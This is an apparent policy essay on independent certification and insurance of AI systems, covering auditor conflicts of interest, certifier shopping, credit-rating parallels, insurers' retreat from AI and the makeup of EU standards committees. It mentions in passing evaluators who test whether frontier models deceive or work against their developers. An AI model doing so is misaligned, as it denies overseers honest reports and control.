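Suppose the fee is $3 million, the agency is right 80 percent of the time, a bad investment has a 10 percent chance of failing, and the agency's future profits are worth $50 million. Lying has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $4 million, which is more than the fee, so the agency does better by being honest. In a boom, the chance of failure might drop to 5 percent. The expected cost would then fall to $2 million, and the agency would do better by lying.

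The argument from reputation is weaker still for AI catastrophes. If a badly protected model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe while anyone was still watching, the same certifier would need $375 million in future profits for honesty to be worth more than a $3 million fee. Few AI auditors are nearly that large. Reputation, like regulatory markets, should work better for frequent harms.

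Bolton and colleagues identify two other conditions that encourage inflated ratings. The first is a large number of investors who trust ratings without question, since these investors will pay more for a highly rated bond. Rules that require fund managers to buy highly rated bonds may create such investors, because the managers have less reason to check the bonds themselves. A hospital that must buy certified software might likewise trust the certificate without checking the software.

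The second condition is a client that brings in a lot of business, as every frontier developer would for an AI certifier. Studies they cite found that credit rating agencies gave more favorable ratings to large issuers of complex securities, and that ratings of mortgage securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom.

In the model, investors can always tell after a failure whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, which makes reputation a stronger check on lying. But after an AI disaster, a certifier could plausibly say that it had used the best tests available, and outsiders might never know whether it had believed the results.

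### Banning fees and ties that reward a pass

Under the simplest remedy, the developer still chooses the certifier but can't pay more for a good result. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three main credit-rating agencies that issuers would pay up front, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, charging up front removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings. But issuers can still hide a bad rating and buy another, so agencies would also have to publish every rating they give. An agency with a guaranteed fee might put less effort into its ratings, so someone would have to oversee its methods.

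The FRONTIER Act's ban on tying annual auditors' pay to their results has another gap. Even if this year's fee is fixed, a dissatisfied client can choose not to renew the contract next year. The certifier with four clients in the earlier example could obey such a ban and still lose a quarter of its income for being strict.

Assessors can also have a conflict of interest if they regularly contract with a single company, own shares in it, or hope to work there (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The paper notes that some of the best-qualified assessors will come from AI companies and may be unable to sell their shares for some time. Banning all shareholdings would exclude them when few people can do the work. A less restrictive rule would bar them only from assessing their former employer, though they could still profit from being hard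 on its rivals.

Koivula and Tlaie would also require assessors to rotate, as Britain does for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation reduces what a certifier can earn from pleasing any one client. But auditors in Gujarat falsified many reports even though the state already had a three-year limit. If the developer picks the replacement, a reputation for leniency still helps a certifier win work.

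### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie's main proposal is for AI companies to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated that, at 2025 spending levels, each leading company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American corporations pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly because antitrust authorities may object when competitors pool their money.

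No single developer could then fire an assessor for a bad report, but developers could still put pressure on the fund. If three companies contributed $50 million, $30 million and $20 million, the largest could cut the budget in half by leaving. The fund's managers would know this when they decided how firmly to defend an assessor. Compulsory contributions would remove the threat of leaving, but they would require a law, and the companies might still influence the fund through its advisers.

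The fund also doesn't necessarily make assessors accurate. Assessors with guaranteed work might become lazy, which Bolton and colleagues feared would happen with agencies paid up front. Gujarat addressed this problem by re-checking auditors' work and paying them based on accuracy, and an AI fund could do the same for tests with measurable results.

### Assigning the certifier

A regulator could instead choose the certifier itself and let developers pay. It could pick one at random, as in Gujarat, or have an official decide, as the EU seems to intend for the systems its AI Office oversees.

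A random draw needs a reasonable number of candidates. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms, all certified to do roughly the same work. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialized. A team that studies whether models deceive their developers may know little about viruses. With three qualified candidates for each kind of risk, a developer would meet the same one every few years and could still hope for favorable treatment in return for a future job or consulting contract.

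An official could match specialists to models better than a lottery could, but could also send the harshest certifier to a company the government disliked. A lottery among certifiers qualified for the particular risk would be a reasonable compromise, provided that the developer did not decide who qualified.

### Paying from public money

In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the money to pay the auditors, so the plants under the new system didn't pay them. The experiment is sometimes presented as evidence for making companies pay into a common fund, but it didn't test that. The closest equivalent in AI would be a government or a foundation that paid private certifiers.

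Cost is not much of an obstacle to government funding. A government would spend $300 million a year if it paid $50 million for each of six developers, the upper end of Koivula and Tlaie's range, and it could recover the money by taxing the developers.

Changing who pays the certifier can introduce a new bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings can favor investors' interests when investors pay for them, and that closer scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced this bias. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, wants it rated highly. Similarly, a government that pays for certification might want lenient treatment for a company it regards as a national champion and strict treatment for one that has criticized it. Long contracts and published findings would limit this, but a certifier with only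 one possible customer always has a reason to please that customer.

### Making the assessor pay for accidents

The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk also has money at stake. The developer would still choose and pay its insurer. But an insurer that won business by being lenient would have to pay for the accidents that followed.

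Suppose a developer has $500 million of cover and a 2 percent chance each year of causing a loss of that size. The insurer would pay out an average of $10 million a year. A new safeguard would cost $2 million a year and halve the risk. A certifier gains nothing by insisting on the safeguard and may lose the client. The safeguard would reduce the insurer's average payout by $5 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount large enough to cover the safeguard and still save money.

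The insurer would still need someone to test the model. It could employ its own engineers or hire one of the independent verifiers, who would then work for a client that loses money if they miss something. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends licensing verifiers, partly because insurers can't now see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist.

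*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives several examples of insurers improving safety. American car insurers paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Early nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI, though the research predates the job. Examples of success also can't show how often insurers fail.

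One reason insurers fail to reduce risk is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks once someone else will pay for the damage. An insurer has to reduce risk by more than its cover increases it. It can make the developer pay the first part of any loss, adjust the premium to the developer's precautions, monitor the developer during the year and refuse claims after reckless behavior. Insurers have sometimes neglected these measures and charged too little to win customers. They may do this for years without consequence if the losses they underpriced are rare, and relying on a certifier's reputation has the same problem.

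Insurers also care about what they have to pay, which may differ from the harm done. If courts don't hold the developer responsible, the insurer loses nothing. Weil and Arnold (2025) therefore argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, current American law generally makes AI developers liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. An insurer might then find it cheaper to pay for good lawyers than for safer models. Trout reports that some cyber insurers provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, since a written account of its mistakes could help the people suing it.

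### Losses too large to insure

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the limit of its policy. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide. If a model had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss of that size, society's expected loss would be $100 million a year and the insurers' $3 million. A $10 million precaution that halved the risk would save society $50 million but the insurers only $1.5 million, so they wouldn't insist on it.

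The developer might not care enough either. It can lose no more than it owns, and a catastrophe that bankrupted it would leave victims or taxpayers to pay the rest. Insurance should correct this, but only up to the amount covered.

Insurers can't easily raise the limits, because they rely on their customers not all having accidents at once. Thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model, so a single fault could produce claims from all of them on the same day. CSIS compares this to insuring against terrorism or a pandemic. It wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents.

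A backstop protects insurers and victims, but it can revive moral hazard if developers don't pay for the protection in proportion to their risk. In the American nuclear program, the fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one whose plant had the same output.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory government program that would charge developers a fee, based on estimated risk, each time they trained a large model. To set the fees, the government would survey experts, including people who work for the developers, and reward answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory this encourages honesty, because people tend to underestimate how many others share their private view. Developers would still want to report low risks, so the government might ignore a developer's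 answer when calculating that developer's fee.

The fee could discourage dangerous training even when the possible disaster is too large for any government to compensate the victims. But it then works as a tax rather than as insurance, and nobody loses money by estimating the risk badly. So for the risks that worry people most, an insurer no longer has its main advantage over a certifier.

### Insurers are leaving AI

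Any mandate would have to overcome insurers' current reluctance to cover AI. By December 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025). Mosaic, another insurer, said AI was too much of a "black box". In April 2026, *The Information* reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for such exclusions in 2026.

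Many of these policies belong to ordinary businesses that use AI, and most existing ones probably still cover it. The exclusions will matter more as companies renew their policies. A few specialist insurers are adding AI cover instead of excluding it. CFC, for example, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. But specialist policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, far less than the $1.5 billion legal settlement Anthropic has agreed to.

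Riedenstein thinks insurers' withdrawal could improve safety, because businesses that can't get cover will demand better standards and testing. That happened to some extent with cyberattacks, where insurers' worries helped make multi-factor authentication normal. The withdrawal gives customers a reason to ask for safer AI, but it leaves insurers with no financial stake in whether they get it.

If a government required $1 billion of insurance now, most developers probably couldn't buy it. The largest might set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. This would satisfy a carelessly written law, but the developer would again control its own assessment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends banning pure captives, limiting the mandate to catastrophic risks, and encouraging a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual (one owned by its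 customers).

A mutual insurer owned by AI companies would give each of them a financial reason to watch the others. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to strengthen that incentive by making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them. Some of the largest American law firms already insure each other through mutuals, although they compete for clients. A mutual would be less independent than a separate insurer. No member could control it alone, but the members might all agree to ignore an expensive safeguard or make conditions hard for a newcomer.

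### The power to refuse cover

Insurers can have great power over an industry without authority to regulate it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped taking Iranian cargoes and the country's exports collapsed. CSIS uses the case to show how much trade depends on insurance. The case also shows that a government can use insurers to stop an activity far beyond its borders.

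If the law required frontier developers to carry insurance, an insurer could keep a model off the market by refusing to cover it. Competition would weaken that power, because a refused developer could try another insurer. Trout's single specialized insurer would not face that competition. It would have better information and more influence over safety than several small insurers, but it would also have close to a veto over a model's release.

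Insurers don't have to weigh the public interest against their own losses. A medical chatbot might save many lives and still be a bad risk for its insurer, who would pay for the patients it harmed and receive nothing for those it helped. A developer could offer a higher premium, but a small company with a useful product might not be able to afford one. CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to leave public safety to companies that voters can't remove. It argues, however, that legislation on fast-moving technology has often been politically impossible or already out of date when enacted, and that insurers' requirements did more than federal law to shape companies' defenses against hackers.

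State insurance regulators oversee insurers' finances and treatment of customers, but they generally don't tell insurers which risks to accept. A mandate could require the insurer to cover every developer at some price. American antitrust law already forbids insurers to organize a boycott, which gives some protection to a developer shut out by a mutual. A general duty to offer cover would protect that developer better, but it would also take away the insurer's strongest means of making a careless developer change, unless the insurer could charge a premium the developer couldn't afford.

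## One certifier or many

A single certifier, like a single insurer, would have great power over developers and could overcharge them, keep them waiting or tell their customers very little. If there are several certifiers, developers can put pressure on one by threatening to go to another.

### What a monopoly certifier reveals

In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) showed that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing almost nothing. A simple example shows why anyone might pay for a certificate that reveals so little.

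Imagine many developers whose systems are worth between 0 and 100 to a buyer, spread evenly over that range. Each developer knows what its own system is worth, but buyers know only the range. The certifier can measure every system exactly, but it sells a certificate that shows only that the developer hired it.

Buyers assume that a developer without the certificate has something to hide, so they treat its system as worth 0. If every developer gets certified, the average certified system is worth 50, so buyers will pay 50 for one and the certifier can charge just under 50. A developer sells its system for 50 whether it is worth 90 or 10, pays almost all of that to the certifier, and still does slightly better than it would without a certificate. Buyers pay a fair price on average but can't tell a good system from a bad one.

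In Lizzeri's more general result, the monopoly certifier reveals only whether a seller meets some minimal standard. Buyers may therefore learn little about how good a system is from a pass issued by the only certifier in the market, even if the certifier knows much more.

The certifier could earn just as much by publishing exact scores and charging each developer according to its score, such as 90 for a system worth 90. A ban on result-based fees, one of the remedies for leniency, would prevent this. Under a flat fee of 50, a developer whose system is worth 20 wouldn't buy a certificate that reveals its value. But Pollrich and Strausz (2023) show in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* that a certifier limited to flat fees can earn the same profit by blurring the scores, so the ban would only leave the public with less information.

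Lawmakers could get around this by requiring both a flat fee and exact scores. In the example, the certifier would then earn the most by charging 25. Only developers with systems worth more than 50 would pay, and buyers would offer 25 for any uncertified system, since that is the average value of those systems. The certifier would collect an average of 12.5 per developer, a quarter of what it made by revealing nothing.

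### What a competitor changes

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Suppose a second certifier enters the market and offers exact scores for a fee of 10. A developer with a system worth 90 now keeps 80 instead of almost nothing, so it switches. Every developer with a system worth more than 10 has the same reason to switch. Only the worst tenth of the market still wants the first certifier's certificate, so nobody will pay 50 for it.

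The grading of collectible sports cards provides some evidence of this. In field experiments reported in *That's News to Me*, Jin, Kato and List found that the first professional grader's certificates gave inexperienced traders new information but added little for experienced dealers. Later graders competed with the first by using finer grades.

A more informative certificate helps only if buyers trust it. *Unpricable Information and Certificate Hell*, a forum post, imagines a monopolist who sells everyone a certificate that they are not the worst person in the world. Nobody can compete with the monopolist, because people assume that anyone with a different certificate is the worst person trying to hide it. A milder version of this happens in credit ratings, where California's largest public pension fund accepts only ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programs,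 according to the commentary site Open Banker. A smaller agency's ratings could be better and still be useless to an issuer who wants to sell to those programs.

### Does the model fit AI?

Buyers in the example treat an uncertified system as worthless, but the frontier models on sale today all lack certificates and sell very well. If certification were voluntary, an AI certifier would therefore have much less power than the one in the example. But if the law forbade selling a model without a certificate, an uncertified model would earn nothing, however highly customers thought of it. Requiring a certificate from a single private body would come close to recreating the conditions for Lizzeri's result.

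A developer might still use a model it can't sell, for example to speed up its own research, and that would limit what the certifier could charge. By Pollrich and Strausz's formula, the certifier can take at most the difference between what buyers would pay and what the developer could get without the certifier. If each system were worth 20 less to its developer than to buyers, but never less than 0, the most the certifier could take would fall from 50 to 18 per developer.

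For competition among certifiers to work, customers must also care about what the certifiers measure. A bank that buys a coding assistant might pay more for one that makes fewer errors. It has less reason to pay more for one that won't help a stranger build a weapon, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Competition could therefore produce good certificates for reliability and poor ones for catastrophic risk.

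Lizzeri assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, but a frontier developer may not know how dangerous its model is. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2022) studies a seller who at first knows no more than the buyers and can hide a bad result. It finds that a certifier facing such a seller profits from making its test less accurate.

In the paper's basic example, here put into dollars, a product is equally likely to be worth nothing or $100 million. The certifier tests it for free but charges a fee to publish the score. With a perfectly accurate test, the certifier is guaranteed about $25 million on average, because the seller pays a fee of just under $50 million half the time. If the certifier instead gives a score of 75 to one in nine of the worthless products and one in three of the valuable ones, sellers will pay to publish a 75 too. The certifier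 then collects its fee more often and earns almost $28 million on average. The best possible noisy test guarantees it nearly $32 million. Ali and colleagues conclude that a certifier's profits are not in themselves evidence that its information benefits anyone else.

Quality is fixed in Lizzeri's first model, but developers can make their systems safer. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, let sellers choose quality. Even a monopoly certifier then leads them to offer better products than they would without one, though not as good as if buyers had full information.

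### The best of three opinions

The weakness of a competitive market is certifier shopping, in which a developer seeks several opinions and uses only the most favorable. This can produce bad certificates even if every certifier is honest.

Suppose three certifiers each wrongly pass an unsafe system 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all three fail the system is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent. A developer who can try all three and hide the failures therefore has a 48.8 percent chance of getting at least one certificate. With five certifiers, that chance rises to 67.2 percent.

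A certificate is less reliable when developers can choose among several opinions. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems are unsafe, and that certifiers pass a safe system 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 20 percent of the time. If each developer gets one opinion, about 5 percent of the certified systems are unsafe. If each can get three independent opinions and show the most favorable, the share is about 11 percent, even though no certifier has lowered its standards and the certificates look the same.

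Shopping among certifiers lets a careless developer find a lenient one, but it also protects a careful developer from one that is mistaken or hostile. If a developer with a safe system has a 10 percent chance of failing at any one certifier, being able to try three reduces its chance of failing at all of them to one in a thousand.

Credit rating agencies made it especially easy to shop for a rating. Ali and colleagues describe how an agency often gives an issuer an informal preliminary rating before the issuer decides whether to go ahead. An issuer that declines may pay a smaller fee or none. According to a 2009 SEC report, investors don't find out when an issuer has obtained a rating and decided not to use it.

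### Why complexity makes shopping worse

Issuers have paid for ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became badly inflated only in the 2000s. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp pointed to the growing complexity of what the agencies were rating. Honest agencies reach nearly the same conclusion about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by choosing among them. Their estimates differ more when a bond is complex, so the most favorable one, which the issuer can choose, is further from the truth.

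If three certifiers' scores are each right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it will be about 8.5 points too high.

Skreta and Veldkamp's argument assumes that investors don't account for ratings shopping. Ali and colleagues cite evidence that investors in financial markets do at least partly account for it, as one would expect of professionals. A hospital administrator or a juror who sees a certificate for an AI system has less experience to draw on.

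Certifiers could probably agree on how often the medical chatbot gives dangerous advice about drug doses. They would disagree far more about whether a frontier developer's safeguards are good enough to prevent an engineered epidemic. Developers would therefore gain most from shopping for a lenient certifier on the judgments that worry people most.

### What Fitch's growth did to ratings

For most of the twentieth century, Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch, a much smaller agency, began growing through mergers in 1997. Its share of ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth that year to about a third by 2007.

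Politicians and investors had long called for more competition among credit rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether it helped by comparing industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. They found that as Fitch's share increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and these ratings became a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded.

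S&P's ratings also predicted default less well when competition from Fitch was stronger. In industries and years with little competition from Fitch, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments. With strong competition, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, and it might have grown where defaults were already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn checked this by predicting defaults from companies' accounts. The predictions were as accurate in industries where Fitch was strong as elsewhere, which counts against that explanation. They also found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's profits or demand for debt.

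Ratings shopping is probably not the reason either, because Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95 percent of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so an issuer who hired Fitch could hardly avoid the other two. Becker and Milbourn suggest that the older agencies may have had less reason to protect their reputations once they expected to lose business to Fitch.

In the earlier example, a certifier tempted by a $3 million fee stayed honest because lying had an expected cost of $4 million in future profits. If a new competitor took a third of those profits, the expected cost would drop to about $2.7 million, and lying would pay. But if competition also cut the fee to $2 million, honesty would again be more profitable. Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

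The evidence is also disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined Fitch's growth and found that the apparent inflation depends on how researchers account for differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn's study is a good reason not to assume that adding a certifier will improve quality, but it doesn't prove that adding one will reduce it.

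Newer agencies that rate private loans, which investment funds make directly to companies, may provide another test. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, that these ratings may be "systemically" inflated. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, attached the article to a public response.

### Three rating agencies and four audit firms

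Even after decades of calls for competition, the markets for ratings and large audits have very few suppliers. In 2024 S&P had 34.87 percent of the British ratings market, Moody's 28.41 percent and Fitch 28.35 percent, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*. That left less than 9 percent for the other six registered agencies.

Carrier Management (2013) reported that the larger agencies' share of all U.S. ratings fell only from 98.8 percent in 2007 to 96.5 percent in 2012, despite the financial crisis in between. Langenbucher considers the market's structure essentially unchanged since then.

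The EU tried to help small credit rating agencies. A company that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider one with less than 10 percent of the market, and must document its decision if it appoints none, as the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow explains. A company can easily comply by considering a small agency and then hiring the usual ones. Unclear wording also hindered enforcement, according to PwC Legal. ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) reports that the three largest agencies still had more than 90 percent of the market about ten years after lawmakers began supporting small ones.

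Auditing is similar. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit nearly all of the companies in the S&P 500. A company may have fewer than four to choose from, because American law bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. If a bank wants to replace one of the four as its auditor and relies on another for consulting, it has two left.

### Why AI certification could end up the same way

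A frontier certifier would have high fixed costs and very few customers. Suppose each certifier needs $30 million a year for specialist staff, computing and secure offices. Six developers sharing one certifier would each have to pay $5 million a year, but if they were split evenly among three certifiers, each would have to pay $15 million.

A developer might gladly pay the extra $10 million to have a choice of certifiers, because in the earlier example of a delayed release it would lose that much profit in 12 days. Customers and taxpayers benefit less directly from that choice, and they might prefer one certifier that developers can't easily replace.

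Staff would be hard to find at any salary. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared oversight in nine areas, including aircraft safety, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks to outsiders were severe, information was sensitive, claims were expensive to check and a few companies dominated the industry. Much of that applies to frontier AI. The comparison describes what governments have done but doesn't measure whether it worked.

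Some safety tests involve sensitive information, which could exclude many private certifiers. A certifier may need staff with security clearances to test whether a model can help with biological weapons or break into military networks. Governments grant those clearances, so they could limit the number of certifiers without refusing any a license.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could run tests that need only an ordinary user's access, and could check developers' governance and security. The public bodies might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Having few developers makes this more feasible, because a government office that can't expand quickly could still handle the work.

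### Who might enter the market

The nonprofits METR and Transluce have some of the most relevant experience, but they and similar groups can take on only so much work. Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI. To do the same at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36 people at once, all able to judge whether a frontier model is working against its developer.

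The Big Four accounting firms have the opposite problem. Langenbucher reports that PwC is the furthest along of the four in AI assurance. PwC has hundreds of thousands of employees, but presumably few have tested a frontier model. The firms do know how to examine a company's records and procedures, and they have reputations to protect. They could also have conflicts of interest, since many companies that need an AI audit already pay one of them for advice.

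Product-testing companies such as DEKRA and the TÜV companies together employ tens of thousands of people and have long experience issuing certificates. Many of Europe's notified bodies for AI will probably come from this group, though France may rely more on public institutions, including its national metrology and testing laboratory.

Start-ups tend to specialize in particular laws or technical questions. BABL AI carries out the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software, and ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, audits algorithms for companies, regulators and prosecutors. Credo AI, Britain's Holistic AI and Switzerland's LatticeFlow AI also sell compliance services. Langenbucher points out that such new entrants lack the reputations of established auditors, so they have less to lose from a bad certificate.

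A firm that can check hiring software for bias may have no one who can test a model on virology. For any one kind of catastrophic risk, a developer might find only two or three organizations able to do the work, so a long list of entrants doesn't make the market for frontier certification competitive.

### Can rules stop certifier shopping?

A minimum standard gives developers less reason to shop for a lenient certifier. If every certifier must count partly dangerous answers as failures, a developer can't choose one that counts them as passes. A minimum standard is also the main safeguard in regulatory markets. It works less well when certifiers have to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, since two certifiers can apply the same wording and reach different conclusions.

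Another remedy is to make developers disclose every certifier they approach and every result. In the example with 100 systems, suppose a developer reveals that two certifiers failed its system before a third passed it. The system then has about a 78 percent chance of being unsafe, compared with 20 percent for an untested system, so a hospital that knew about the failures would do better to ignore the certificate.

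Developers could avoid a disclosure rule by asking certifiers about their methods before hiring one. The rule would therefore have to cover preliminary findings and informal tests, or developers could use these to shop for a favorable certifier, as bond issuers have done with preliminary credit ratings. The EU already requires a developer to declare that it hasn't applied to another notified body, and it requires notified bodies to report refusals.

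Requiring disclosure can also backfire where certification is voluntary, as it is in California and Connecticut. Ali and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Matthews and Postlewaite about sellers who don't yet know their own quality. If sellers may hide their results, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad one, so sellers get tested and publish. If sellers must publish every result, buyers assume a silent seller was never tested, so sellers stop getting tested. Mandatory disclosure is safer when testing is mandatory too.

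Requiring second opinions counters shopping for certifiers more directly, because the developer can't discard unfavorable opinions. The figures below use the same certifiers as before, who pass 20 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones.

| Rule | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One opinion | 20% | 90% |
| Any one of three is enough | 48.8% | 99.9% |
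| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Requiring approval from two of three certifiers is better than relying on one on both counts. It also needn't triple the cost, because the third certifier is needed only if the first two disagree. With these numbers, that would happen for about a third of unsafe systems and fewer than a fifth of safe ones. But the developer would still need access to three qualified certifiers, and there may not be three for some risks. A public institute could provide one of the opinions.

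The calculation also assumes that certifiers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that each still wrongly passes 20 percent of unsafe systems, but they all use the same test, and a flaw in it accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points. Shopping would then help developers less, because certifiers would agree more often. But if all three had to approve a system, about 15 percent of unsafe systems would pass, compared with 0.8 percent if their mistakes were independent. A detailed minimum standard could therefore undermine compulsory second opinions, unless it left certifiers free to add their own tests.

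## Who writes the criteria, and whom they keep out

A minimum standard that binds every certifier gives much of the certifiers' power to the people who write it. The medical chatbot from the first section, which gave dangerous advice in 2.4 percent of its answers, would have failed if the limit had been 2 percent instead of 3. Suppose a rival's chatbot gives dangerous advice in only 1.8 percent of its answers, and two of the rival's engineers sit on the committee that sets the limit. They have a commercial reason to argue for 2 percent, though they may also be right that patients deserve the stricter limit.

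Criteria that don't involve scores can still favor one company. A company with 50 doctors can easily follow a rule that a doctor must review every complaint within a day, but a company with two may find it impossible.

### How a committee's draft gets legal force

Most of the detailed criteria for high-risk AI in Europe come from JTC 21, a committee that two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked the two organizations for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, experts join through their national standards bodies and write the drafts in working groups that aim for consensus. National delegations then vote on a draft during the enquiry, when outsiders can also comment, and normally vote again on the final text. Commission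 officials attend the meetings and give advice but don't write the standards.

A finished standard has no legal effect until the Commission has checked it against the AI Act and cited it in the Official Journal. Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a system that meets the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so a regulator who thinks a company's hiring software falls short of one of them has to prove it. For facial recognition and other biometric systems, the standards also help determine whether the developer needs an outside certifier.

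CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission gave them until August 2026. In October 2025 they decided that, to save time, they could publish a draft straight after a successful enquiry, without the second vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the standard's next version, so a small company with a good objection might have to work with the first version for some time. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC also asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active. Such groups are a sensible way to finish a text quickly, but they favor organizations that could afford to take part from the start.

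By December 2026, the Commission appears to have cited only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July and the Commission cited it on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company could follow the standard's procedures closely and still build a system that makes too many mistakes, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything".

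The other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) and the logs a system must keep (*prEN 18229-1*) went to enquiry in May. The cybersecurity standard is planned for publication in January 2027 and the logging standard in May 2027. If the Commission takes three months to cite the logging standard, as it did with EN 18286, developers will have about three months to apply it before the first high-risk rules take effect that December.

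### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages for people described as participants, by themselves or by others. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 percent, from civil society.

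The European Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. According to the answers, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

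The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. Company employees alone make up 38 percent of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. If the questionnaire let consultants describe themselves as independent, committees with much the same makeup could produce both counts. Neither count used a random sample, since one depends on who uses LinkedIn and the other on who answers questionnaires.

A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make similar points, then realizing that they all had the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though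 a delegation's leader has to present the position its national committee has agreed on.

Civil society groups have more trouble taking part. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers, including the time required. The EU funds four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standard-setting, but none of the four can vote. The trade unions' grant averages €366,000 a year and covers standards of every kind, from machinery to AI. The small-business organization still has influence because it leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

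The European Commission considers a large role for industry reasonable, since companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. That argument is strong for deciding how to record a system's errors, but weaker for deciding how many errors a job applicant should have to put up with. Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw, who both took part in the process, make a similar distinction in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. They think the European approach works well for making products compatible and setting minimum safety levels, but has serious shortcomings for fundamental rights.

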